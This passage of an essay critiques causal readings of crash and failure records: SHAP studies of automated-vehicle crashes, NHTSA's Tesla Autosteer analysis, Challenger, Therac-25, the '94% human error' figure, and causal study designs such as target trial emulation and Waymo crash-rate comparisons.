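Crashes in the two groups are equally likely to be severe, but in the file, consumers' crashes appear almost seven times as likely to be severe as test operators' crashes. This is the effect of selective reporting described in the previous section, caused here by a written rule. If a model's only feature were operator type, the SHAP value would be +26 percentage points for a consumer and −4 for a test operator.

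Similar figures can reproduce the severe share in the real dataset. Consumers operated 77.8% of the vehicles in the first study. In the second, 2.2% of automated-driving crashes involved a moderate or worse injury. If 2.2% of crashes were severe in both groups, and companies reported only about 9% of consumers' mild crashes but all other crashes, then 15.3% of reported crashes would be severe, as in the first study. The two studies define severity differently, so this shows only that underreporting of mild crashes could produce a severe share of roughly the observed size.

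Missing entries could add to the problem. By May 2022, NHTSA had received reports of 392 driver-assistance crashes, but it knew the severity of only 98, of which 11 were serious or fatal. The share of serious or fatal crashes is 11% if an analyst drops those of unknown severity and 3% if all of those were mild. Automated-driving records are much more complete. The second study excluded only 43 of 1,520 crashes because of missing or invalid entries.

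Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared their complete cases with the original dataset and found no significant difference in severity or operator type. The severity comparison can include only crashes whose severity was recorded, so it cannot show whether the others were milder. The result for operator type is harder to explain. If consumers' records are much less complete, removing incomplete records should have changed the mix of operators. A reader would want to know how the researchers treated entries marked "unknown".

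The reporting threshold probably explains the rank of operator type, but nobody has shown this. Consumers probably use driver assistance more on fast highways, while automated vehicles crash mostly in cities, so part of the difference in severity may be real.

A researcher could test the explanation by applying the same threshold to both groups. They would keep only the test-vehicle crashes that met one of the conditions for driver assistance, such as a towed vehicle or an air bag deployment, and then retrain the model. If operator type fell far down the ranking, the threshold was probably responsible for its original position. If it stayed at the top, the roads, the drivers, the technology or the manufacturers' incomplete knowledge of consumers' crashes could still explain it.

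In the study's robustness checks, the top five features kept their order when the researchers trained a model without synthetic crashes, and the model did almost as well on crashes from 2021 onwards, with a ROC-AUC of 0.781. These checks are worthwhile for a prediction model, but a reporting artefact could easily pass them, because a reporting rule that stays in force also produces a stable pattern.

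### What the other leading features record

Two of the other leading features would be hard to read as causes even if every company reported every crash.

The number of years since the crash is the calendar year counted backwards. It also indicates the source of the record, since federal reporting began in mid-2021 and nearly all earlier crashes must come from California's test reports or the news. Zhang, Wu and colleagues concede that it is only a coarse indicator of how technology has changed. Yet their results use it to compare "newer" and "older" vehicles, even though a ten-year-old car that crashed last year would count as new, and they suggest that older vehicles drive more like humans.

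The area of contact is part of the crash and a likely mediator, since better braking could turn a head-on collision into a glancing one. It's a reasonable feature for predicting injuries after a crash, but not for deciding how to prevent them.

Mileage is a more plausible cause, but its association with severity could also come from how crashes are reported. Among consumers' vehicles, higher mileage went with a higher predicted chance of severe injury. Cars with high mileage tend to be older and may send less data to the manufacturer, which would then hear mainly about their worst crashes. Among test vehicles, higher mileage went with a lower predicted chance of severe injury. The researchers suggest immature software in early testing as a possible reason, but note that they cannot establish the cause. Only about 280 of the crashes involved test vehicles, so if 5% of those were severe, the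 pattern would rest on about 14 severe crashes.

### Published figures that do not fit together

The first study's recall of 0.625 and F1 score of 0.860 cannot both be right as printed. The F1 score combines recall, the share of severe crashes that the model flags, with precision, the share of flagged crashes that are severe. At that recall, even perfect precision would give an F1 score of only 0.77. The researchers may have averaged the score over severe and milder crashes, although their formula doesn't do this.

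The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The model scored 0.168, while predicting a 15.3% chance of severe injury for every crash would score 0.130. The model probably did worse because the researchers added synthetic severe crashes until these made up half of the training data, which pushes the predicted probabilities up. The model can still rank crashes usefully, as its ROC-AUC suggests, but its probabilities are too inaccurate to take literally, and SHAP values divide up those same predictions among the features.

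The study's dates are also inconsistent. It reports that 80.7% of the crashes happened after 2019 and about 70% happened before 2021, which would put about 650 in 2020. But Zheng and colleagues had only 560 California reports for all years up to March 2023, plus 52 news stories, and federal reporting had not yet begun in 2020. The check on crashes from 2021 onwards depends on these dates, so it is unclear what the researchers tested.

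Several labels also look wrong:

- The study's table places 93.8% of the crashes in work zones and 5.9% in normal conditions. Somebody probably swapped the two, since 95% of the crashes in the second study happened in normal road conditions.
- The table lists 79.2% of the collisions as being with fixed objects and has no category for passenger cars.
- Only 22.3% of the vehicles made contact at the front or rear, although Zheng and colleagues found that the front was the most commonly damaged area.

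If two labels were swapped before training, any SHAP value for "work zone" would describe normal roads, and readers could not detect the mistake from the chart. The problem with contact area matters most because that feature ranked third. These problems do not prove that the ranking is wrong.

### A carefully worded study of a class the model cannot identify

*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* avoids the first study's main problem by using only crashes of automated driving systems, which all had to meet the same low reporting threshold. Its researchers also removed duplicates carefully, merging 2,295 reports into 1,520 crashes and keeping 1,477 of them. Nobody was hurt in 1,336 of these crashes, the worst injury was minor in 109, and it was moderate, serious or fatal in 32.

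The study mainly tests a method for screening synthetic crash records before they enter the training data. It measures success by balanced accuracy, the share of crashes in each class that the model labels correctly, averaged over the three classes. Labelling every crash "no injury" would score 0.333. The best version of the model scored 0.3765. It correctly labelled about 18% of the crashes with minor injuries and none of those with moderate or worse injuries.

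Its overall accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 90.5% for labelling every crash "no injury". That comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers deliberately accepted some false alarms to find more injuries, though they did not find many.

The small number of severe crashes limits what any model could learn. Each test set contained about ten crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Based on the researchers' formula for adding synthetic records, the final model was trained on about 22 real crashes and 120 synthetic ones at this severity. The screening method is meant to make the synthetic records more believable, but it can't add information about severe crashes that nobody observed.

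A model can be informative about a rare outcome without ever predicting it. If it correctly gave most crashes a 1% chance of severe injury and a few a 20% chance, it would be useful even though it would never choose the "severe" label. A ROC-AUC for the severe class alone would measure whether the model gives severe crashes higher scores than the others, which balanced accuracy doesn't. It would therefore be a better guide to whether the model's SHAP ranking for that class deserves attention.

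Posted speed limit ranked first for moderate or worse injuries, followed by the other party's movement and the month. The SHAP values for this class were much smaller than for the other two. When the researchers varied the speed limit in every test record, the average predicted chance of such an injury was about 1.0% at limits up to 35 mph, 2.4% at 40 to 45 mph and 2.7% at 50 mph or more. Only 58 of the real crashes happened on roads with limits that high, and 2.7% of 58 is fewer than two crashes.

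With so few cases, a handful of errors could change the result. NHTSA says that under the earlier orders, companies sometimes classified driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems. Crashes with driver assistance are reportable only above the severity threshold, and they probably happen more often on fast roads. A few of them in the automated-driving file could therefore create a false link between speed limits and severe injury, or strengthen a real one. An analyst could check this quickly, because the federal file has a column for the type of system engaged during the crash.

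June showed the clearest tendency towards moderate or worse injuries. The researchers sensibly declined to give a seasonal explanation, and the pattern may reflect a filing deadline. Until the June 2025 amendment, NHTSA required reports of the most serious crashes within one or five days, but allowed until the 15th of the following month for reports of mild automated-driving crashes. The agency began a new data file on 16 June 2025, and the study used the old one, which would usually include a serious crash from early June 2025 but could easily lack a mild one from the same week.

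The crash counts are consistent with this. June has 87 crashes, the fewest of any month, while May has 183. June also raised the predicted chance of a minor injury, as expected if crashes without injuries were missing. The deadline does not explain why February and March raised it too. Removing June 2025 and retraining the model would show whether the deadline is responsible for June's effect.

### Testing the advice on safety testing

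The researchers word most of their findings carefully. They write that the model "associated" conditions with injury classes, that the speed result does not mean speed alone determines severity, and that the model does not reliably recognise the most severe class. They present their recommendations as guidance for safety learning, not final regulatory rules, and add that deployment decisions also need exposure data, simulation and monitoring.

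They advise that tests aimed at routine crashes can emphasise how vehicles and other road users move, while tests aimed at severe injuries need wider coverage of high-speed and more demanding conditions. The advice about severe injuries is good, but it doesn't depend on this study. A vehicle at 50 mph has 2.8 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, so high-speed tests would make sense even if the dataset contained no severe crashes. A study of this kind could add an estimate of how much testing effort high-speed roads deserve, but only if the model could detect severe crashes and the researchers knew how far the vehicles drove on each type of road.

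The contrast between the two kinds of test is harder to defend. The researchers conclude that injury classes reflect different kinds of scenario rather than weaker and stronger versions of one mechanism. But the rankings could also differ because the model learned something about minor injuries and very little about severe ones. The type of road user or object involved was among the leading features for minor injuries and less important for severe ones. Taken literally, this would suggest paying less attention to pedestrians when trying to prevent severe injuries, a dangerous conclusion to draw from 32 crashes. The researchers do not draw it, and elsewhere they stress the vulnerability of pedestrians and cyclists.

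The speed limit result also doesn't establish what anyone should change. An operator could keep its vehicles off roads with limits above 35 mph, but the vehicles would then take longer routes through streets with more pedestrians. The model covers only what happens once there is a crash, so it can't show whether rerouting would reduce severe injuries.

### A procedure for checking other studies

The same checks work for most attribution studies of incident records:

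1. **Name the intervention.** Turn the top-ranked feature into an instruction that somebody could follow. "Change the operator type" would mean replacing consumers with test drivers, which would also change the cars, the roads and the training. If there is no clear instruction, there is no clear causal claim to assess.
2. **Write down each source's entry rule.** Note who had to report, which events, from what date, and which events they might not have known about. The rules in force when the incidents happened are the ones that matter, and a regulator's current web page may describe later ones.
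3. **Find features that encode the source.** Train a second model to predict which source or rule a record came from. The features it relies on are suspects. Then repeat the original analysis within each source and see which findings survive.
4. **Remove consequences of the event.** Sort the columns into those that people could have known before the incident and those that describe the incident or its aftermath. Contact area belongs in the second group, and so does the length of a written summary.
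5. **Check performance on the class being explained.** Count the real cases in that class, and compare the model with a simple rule such as always predicting the average rate. A good overall score can hide complete failure on the rare class that everybody cares about.
6. **Look at features that should not matter.** If the month or a record number ranks high, find out why before interpreting its neighbours. An analyst with the data can also add a column of random numbers and distrust any feature that ranks near it.
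7. **Match the wording to the evidence.** "Among reported crashes, the model predicted more severe injuries for consumers' vehicles" is a claim that the first study can support. "Consumer operation makes crashes more severe" is not. The recommendations need the same scrutiny as the results, because causal claims often return there after the authors have disclaimed them.

The seven checks are more useful for rejecting a causal claim than for confirming one. None of them rules out an unrecorded common cause, so a study can pass them all and still give no basis for a causal claim.

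### What attributions remain good for

SHAP values are still useful for jobs that do not require a causal reading, most obviously debugging. If a chart shows work zones lowering the predicted severity of almost every crash, someone should check the labels before looking for an explanation in road design.

Feature attributions can also expose reporting artefacts. The high rank of operator type is a good reason to read the Standing General Order, and it is worth checking whether the filing deadlines explain the result for June.

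A third use is to sort cases for human review. NHTSA collects crash reports partly to follow up on particular crashes, and by 2022 the reports had informed an investigation of a driver-assistance system. An agency with few investigators could group crashes with similar SHAP values and read a sample from each group. It could also start with the severe crashes that the model had scored as low risk, since something not recorded in the table may have made them severe. The features don't have to be causes for this use, because the sorting only has to save the investigators time.

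Finally, attributions can suggest hypotheses. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that higher speed raised predicted severity less for turning vehicles than for those going straight, which surprised them. They suggest that automated vehicles may turn fast only where the road is easy, such as on a highway ramp with clear visibility, or that the data lack details about the turn or other confounders. They recommend using simulation logs and detailed vehicle data to find out which explanation is right.

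## Safety investigations that drew misleading lessons

People drew wrong causal lessons from failure records long before SHAP existed. None of the four cases below involved SHAP, but in each, someone inferred from a pattern in the records what a change had done or would do, and the records did not support that inference.

### Tesla Autosteer: a crash rate with missing miles

In May 2016, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In its closing report, NHTSA (2017) also compared crash rates before and after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The agency used mileage and airbag deployment records that Tesla had supplied for 43,781 cars, and wrote that the crash rate had dropped by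 "almost 40 percent" after installation.

Fortune (2017) reported that the agency's data supported Elon Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and saving lives. After another driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in March 2018, Tesla said the government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%.

That conclusion would have been doubtful even with perfect mileage data. According to a footnote in NHTSA's report, the rates cover all miles driven after installation, including those with Autopilot switched off. Some of the "before" miles also came from cars without automatic emergency braking or forward collision warning, which Tesla had introduced before Autosteer. The Drive's *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* points out that insurance researchers credited those two features with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions, which could account for much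 of the drop.

In May 2018, NHTSA called its analysis a "cursory comparison" that did not assess Autosteer's effectiveness, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2018). The agency had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, since that could have justified further investigation. A crude rate is a sensible way to check that, but Tesla was using the result to estimate how many crashes Autosteer prevented.

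The arithmetic was also unsound. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm, requested the data from NHTSA in February 2017, sued when the agency did not supply them, and received them in November 2018. Its 2019 report, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, groups the cars by how much of their mileage was recorded.

| Mileage on record | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
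|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Gap around installation | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| First reading after installation, none before | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| No reading near installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

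The bottom row gives NHTSA's result, a 39% drop in crashes per million miles, from 1.33 before installation (86 ÷ 64.8) to 0.81 after it (192 ÷ 235.9). But 18 of the 86 crashes before installation happened in cars for which the agency had counted no miles from that period.

A crash rate is crashes divided by exposure, so losing miles while keeping the crashes makes the rate too high. Suppose a car's last reading before installation was 2,000 miles and its next reading was 8,000. NHTSA's method counted the 6,000 miles in between as neither before nor after. In the second row of the table, the missing miles add up to about 58.5 million, more than twice the "before" miles on record. The result for those cars depends on where the missing miles belong:

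| Treatment of the missing miles | Crashes per million miles before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in NHTSA's method | 1.59 | 0.71 | −55% |
| All after installation | 1.59 | 0.37 | −77% |
| Half before, half after | 0.69 | 0.49 | −30% |
| All before installation | 0.44 | 0.71 | +60% |

Another 41 million miles before installation would have erased the drop for the whole fleet. That averages less than 1,800 miles per car across the cars in the second and third rows of the first table.

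For the cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. In a statement printed in Electrek's *Claim that Tesla's crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds*, Tesla objected that this analysis dismissed all but 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. Randy Whitfield of Quality Control Systems said in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* that the firm had accounted for every car and "dismissed nothing". Those 5,714 cars also supplied 65% of all the "before" miles on record, which weakens Tesla's objection. NHTSA said only that it was reviewing the firm's report with interest.

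Still, the 59% increase is poor evidence that Autosteer was dangerous. It rests on 96 crashes, and its rough 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 143%. A car wrecked before Autosteer became available could never receive it, so the "before" rate probably leaves out some of the worst early crashes. The cars with complete mileage also crashed more often after installation than the other groups, which suggests they were not typical. In Quality Control Systems Corp.'s own statistical model, cars that drove further were less likely to crash, which the firm took as a possible sign that even the complete records were inaccurate.

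Tesla has since relied on a comparison that accounts for miles driven. For the second quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 6.88 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.45 million miles without it, according to The Autopian's *Is Tesla Miscounting Crashes To Make Autopilot Seem Safer?*. Road type confounds this comparison because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. When Goodall (2023) adjusted Tesla's earlier figures for road type in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, the apparent advantage of Autopilot over driving with simpler assistance shrank from 43% to 10%.

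### Challenger: the flights without damage

On the night of 27 January 1986, NASA discussed the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger with Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets. The forecast was 31°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Some engineers feared the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals between the segments of each booster.

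Seven earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings in these joints. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) describes a plot of the damage on those seven flights against temperature. The coldest flight had three damaged rings, but a flight at 75°F had two, and the five in between had one each. The points formed a rough U, and participants concluded that the flight history contained no evidence of a temperature effect. In its final recommendation, Thiokol called the temperature data "not conclusive" and supported the launch. A joint in the right booster leaked hot gas, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died.

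The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* identified the mistake. The comparison left out every flight without damage, apparently because people thought those flights had nothing to say about the cause of damage. Adding them changes the picture:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
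| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

Only four of the 24 flights were cold, and all four were among the seven with damage. This pattern is visible only when the undamaged flights are included. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line for "cold" was chosen after the damage was known. Unlike users of an AI incident database, NASA had records of the uneventful cases.

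Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then fitted a logistic regression, a model in which the log odds of damage change by a constant amount per degree, to data from 23 flights. They combined this with estimates of how damage leads to a leak, and put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. Both figures are rough, and the first requires extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. The misleading pattern also depended on very little data. In *Challenger*, a teaching note that reprints the paper's introduction, Cherry asks whether people would have read the plot correctly if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

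Even the full table shows only an association. During the programme, NASA had raised the air pressure in its pre-launch leak test, which engineers expected to make damage more likely, and the putty that protected the joints had also changed. An experiment gave better evidence about the cause. In early 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Arnie Thompson, squeezed an O-ring between two plates, moved the plates slightly apart and timed how long the ring took to fill the gap. The ring never lost contact at 100°F, but it lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. Thompson had set the temperature himself, so leak tests and putty could not explain the difference.

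Edward Tufte, a writer on data graphics, later blamed the engineers' charts, arguing that nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had shown a proper scatterplot of damage against temperature. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, reject this. They report that the engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, and that Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures months earlier without getting them. Their account is hard to reconcile with the plot of seven flights that Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley describe, so it remains unclear who had which data that night. The Rogers Commission attributes the faulty comparison to "the managers".

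Robison and colleagues make the stronger argument about blame. The engineers had first persuaded Thiokol to advise against launching below 53°F. They knew that hot gas had got past the seals at both 53°F and 75°F, that the leak at 53°F was much larger, and that no shuttle had launched in anything close to the forecast cold. That was a good reason to wait, even without proof that temperature affected the seals. But NASA asked Thiokol to reconsider, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Because the engineers now had to prove that the launch was unsafe, "no evidence of a temperature effect" became a reason to launch, although the comparison behind it was badly suited to finding one.

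### Therac-25: a fix as a test of the diagnosis

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), using letters, regulators' files and court documents.

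The misleading lesson came from an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after a few seconds and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. This happened several times. The patient had received many times the intended dose.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected one of the switches that reported the position of a turntable, which moved into place the equipment for spreading or measuring the beam. When they simulated switch faults, they found that a single wrong signal could make the computer misread the turntable's position. AECL changed the design and claimed that the new version reduced the hazard by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet in its final report to the American regulator, AECL admitted that it could only suspect the cause of the accident.

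AECL had shown that a faulty switch could cause an overdose, but not that one had caused this overdose. The factor of 100,000 applied to the risk from switch faults, and would have applied to the overall risk to patients only if switch faults were the main source of overdoses.

Four more patients received overdoses after the Hamilton accident, two in Yakima, Washington, and two in Tyler, Texas. After the second overdose in Tyler, in April 1986, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the failure. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. If she finished editing within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software did not register the change. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure at first because they typed too slowly.

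The last overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, involved a different software fault. The program checked the turntable's position only when a certain variable was not zero. The variable went up by one on each pass but could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in Yakima, but nobody has established this.

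A fix tests the causal claim behind it. If switch faults had caused the overdoses, the new design should have ended them, so the later overdoses were strong evidence against AECL's diagnosis. AECL was slow to use this evidence. When the hospital in Yakima asked about its first injured patient, the company replied that the machine could not have been responsible and that it knew of no similar injuries.

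A period without another overdose would have been much less informative. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first overdose. Suppose the true risk was 1 in 500 and a fix did nothing. The next 500 patients would still have a 37% chance of avoiding an overdose, since (1 − 1/500)^500 ≈ 0.37. That chance would fall to 5% only over about 1,500 patients. A company that changes something after a rare AI failure and sees no repeat for a month may therefore have learned very little about whether the change worked.

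People also disagree about what to call the cause of the Tyler overdoses. The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the Tyler machine, but it also had separate hardware protection, so the fault blew fuses instead of injuring patients. AECL had left that protection out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Either the faulty code or the missing hardware can be blamed, since correcting either would have prevented the overdoses. Leveson and Turner argue that naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake. A consultant hired after the Hamilton accident had recommended an independent check of the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator requested one in November 1985, but AECL did not install it at the time. Such a check could protect patients from a wrongly positioned turntable even if AECL's diagnosis was wrong.

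### "94% of crashes are caused by human error"

The best-known statistic in favour of automated driving comes from an NHTSA survey, and NHTSA warned against using it this way. From 2005 to 2007, the agency's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey sent investigators to the scenes of 5,470 crashes. For each crash, they identified the event that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting out of its lane, and then the immediate reason for that event, which they called the "critical reason". NHTSA's 2015 summary, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*, assigns the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes and to the vehicle and the environment in about 2% each, with the rest unknown.

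According to the summary, the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events and should not be interpreted as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. The Department of Transportation nevertheless treated it as the cause in its 2017 policy *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. In the opening letter, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao called human error the major factor in 94% of fatal crashes and wrote that automated driving could address their "root cause". The letter was also wrong to apply the figure to fatal crashes. The survey covered crashes serious enough to bring an ambulance, few of which were fatal, and it left out the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk driving is common.

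Suppose a driver approaches a badly lit junction in the rain, at the speed limit, and looks at the radio for two seconds. A pedestrian steps out and the car hits her. Under the survey's rules, the investigator correctly records a driver error. But better lighting, a lower speed limit or automatic braking might each have prevented the collision.

In an invented example, investigators assign the critical reason to drivers in 94 of 100 crashes at a junction. A roundabout would have prevented 60 of the 100, automatic braking 50 and a lower speed limit 40. These add up to 150 because more than one change would have prevented some of the crashes. Each crash gets exactly one critical reason, so the shares must add up to 100%. The share of crashes with a given critical reason therefore doesn't measure how many crashes a given change would prevent. SHAP values must also add up to a fixed total, regardless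 of what an intervention would do.

The argument for automation is also incomplete because replacing human drivers removes their errors but introduces the machine's. The survey included no automated vehicles, so it provides no data on how often they would make mistakes. It also did not count the many times a human driver noticed a danger and avoided a crash.

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, sorted the drivers' mistakes in the same survey by type to estimate which crashes automation would prevent. Crashes that resulted only from failures of perception, such as distraction or poor visibility, made up 24% of the total, and crashes involving an incapacitated driver, such as one who was drunk or asleep, made up another 10%. Automated vehicles with perfect perception that never became incapacitated, but otherwise drove like people, would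 therefore prevent about a third of crashes. The rest involved other mistakes, including driving too fast for the conditions and misjudging what another road user would do. The institute argued that avoiding those mistakes would require designers to put safety ahead of passengers' preferences about speed and convenience.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition that includes companies developing the technology, objected that automated vehicles would not be designed to speed or break traffic laws. It said that counting crashes involving such behaviour as preventable would raise the preventable share to 72%. The objection is reasonable, though a vehicle can obey the speed limit and still go too fast for an icy road.

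Both estimates are based on the same crash records and on the assumption that the technology works as intended. One is one third and the other is 72% because they use different assumptions about how automated vehicles would drive. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, urged the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94% figure. She argued that blaming drivers for nearly every crash makes it too easy to excuse everyone else, including the people who design roads and vehicles.

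## Study designs that can estimate causes from incident data

Analysts can estimate a causal effect from incident records if they add the right data and can defend their study design's assumptions. NHTSA's Tesla comparison lacked data on miles driven, and the Challenger plot left out the flights without damage. The added data might be miles driven, a sample of uneventful tasks, the history of each failed system or the dates of a change.

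### Writing down the trial first

Before choosing a method, the analyst should describe the randomised trial that would answer the question, then copy it as closely as the data allow. This is called target trial emulation, and *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* credits the framework to Hernán and Robins. Suppose a company wants to know whether human approval stops its coding agents from destroying customers' data. The trial might look like this:

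| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | Tasks in 2026 in which an agent asks to write to a live database |
| Intervention | A human must approve the agent's plan, or nobody has to |
| Assignment | By lottery, at the moment of the request |
| Time window | From the request until seven days later |
| Outcome | Permanent loss of customer data |
| Effect to estimate | Difference in the risk of loss |

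According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, the 2025 TARGET guideline asks researchers to report parts like these, how they matched each part to real data, and the assumptions required to interpret the results as causal.

Many highly ranked features, such as the year or the length of a summary, fail at this step. The plan also shows that records of data losses alone are not enough, since most tasks in the trial would end without one.

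Without a fixed time window, an analyst can easily mistake a useless safeguard for an effective one. Suppose a company schedules a human check one hour into 500 of its 1,000 tasks, and the check does nothing. In each half, 20 tasks lose data in the first hour and 20 lose it later. An analyst who groups tasks by whether a check took place will find 20 losses in 480 checked tasks (4.2%) and 60 losses in 520 unchecked ones (11.5%). The check seems to cut the risk by nearly two thirds because tasks that lost data in the first hour were never checked, so their losses all count against the unchecked group. Grouping tasks by whether a check was scheduled at the start gives the correct loss rate, 8% in both groups.

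Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. It is one of several errors that researchers introduce through their choice of study design. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a sample of 200 observational drug studies in which 70% had at least one such error. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* recommends explicitly emulating a target trial to avoid these errors. But emulation can't adjust for a common cause that nobody recorded. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* compared emulations with real trials and reached a cautiously optimistic conclusion, but found emulation most useful when it could follow the trial closely.

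The choice of design then depends on what the analyst has besides the incident records.

| Question | Extra data | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Does one kind of system fail more often than another for the same amount of use? | Miles or tasks for each, by place and type of use | Exposure-based rates |
| Does a setting make failure more likely? | The same setting for a sample of uneventful tasks | Case-control study |
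| Did something temporary trigger the failure? | Each failed system's own earlier history | Case-crossover study |
| Does a protection help the person who has it, once an incident happens? | None, if harm to somebody else would have put the incident in the file anyway | Levitt and Porter's restriction |
| Did an update, rollout or withdrawal change the failure rate? | Dates, and rates before and after for a group that did not change | Difference-in-differences |

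### Crash rates per mile: Waymo and human drivers

When NHTSA first published its automated-vehicle crash reports in 2022, it warned that they could not be used to compare manufacturers, because it did not know how many vehicles were operating or how many miles they had driven. The insurers' research institute, IIHS (2026), has asked the agency to require every fleet to report its monthly mileage by location.

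Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

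The causal question is how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same miles. The main assumption is that, after adjustment, those miles were as dangerous as the ones behind the human rate. Place matters a great deal here, since the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. The calculation therefore applies each city's human rate to the miles that Waymo drove there:

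expected crashes = Σ (human rate in the city × Waymo's miles in the city) ≈ 1,024

Waymo had about 183. Within each city, the company also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and it leaves freeways out of the human figures. It has not adjusted for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Waymo and human drivers also report crashes differently. Waymo must report every crash in which anybody alleges an injury, but NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo corrects for this by, in effect, dividing the police-reported human rate by 0.68. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the difference would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury figures are uncorrected, which probably makes them a little unfavourable to Waymo.

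*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) instead left the human crash figures unadjusted and filtered the automated-vehicle crashes. IIHS researchers read the narrative of every automated-vehicle crash and excluded the 78% they judged too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

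Insurance claims are a third measure and don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers overall, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of the gap.

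Waymo does much better than human drivers under all three methods, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. For human drivers in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the 6.71 on Waymo's page. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts its cars serve. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below Teoh and colleagues' figure.

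About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, which also affects the comparison because fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Whether to adjust for them depends on the question. A city measuring the total effect of robotaxis should count both the benefit of empty cars and the extra miles they drive. An engineer measuring how well the software protects passengers should compare only occupied cars.

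### What critics of the comparison dispute

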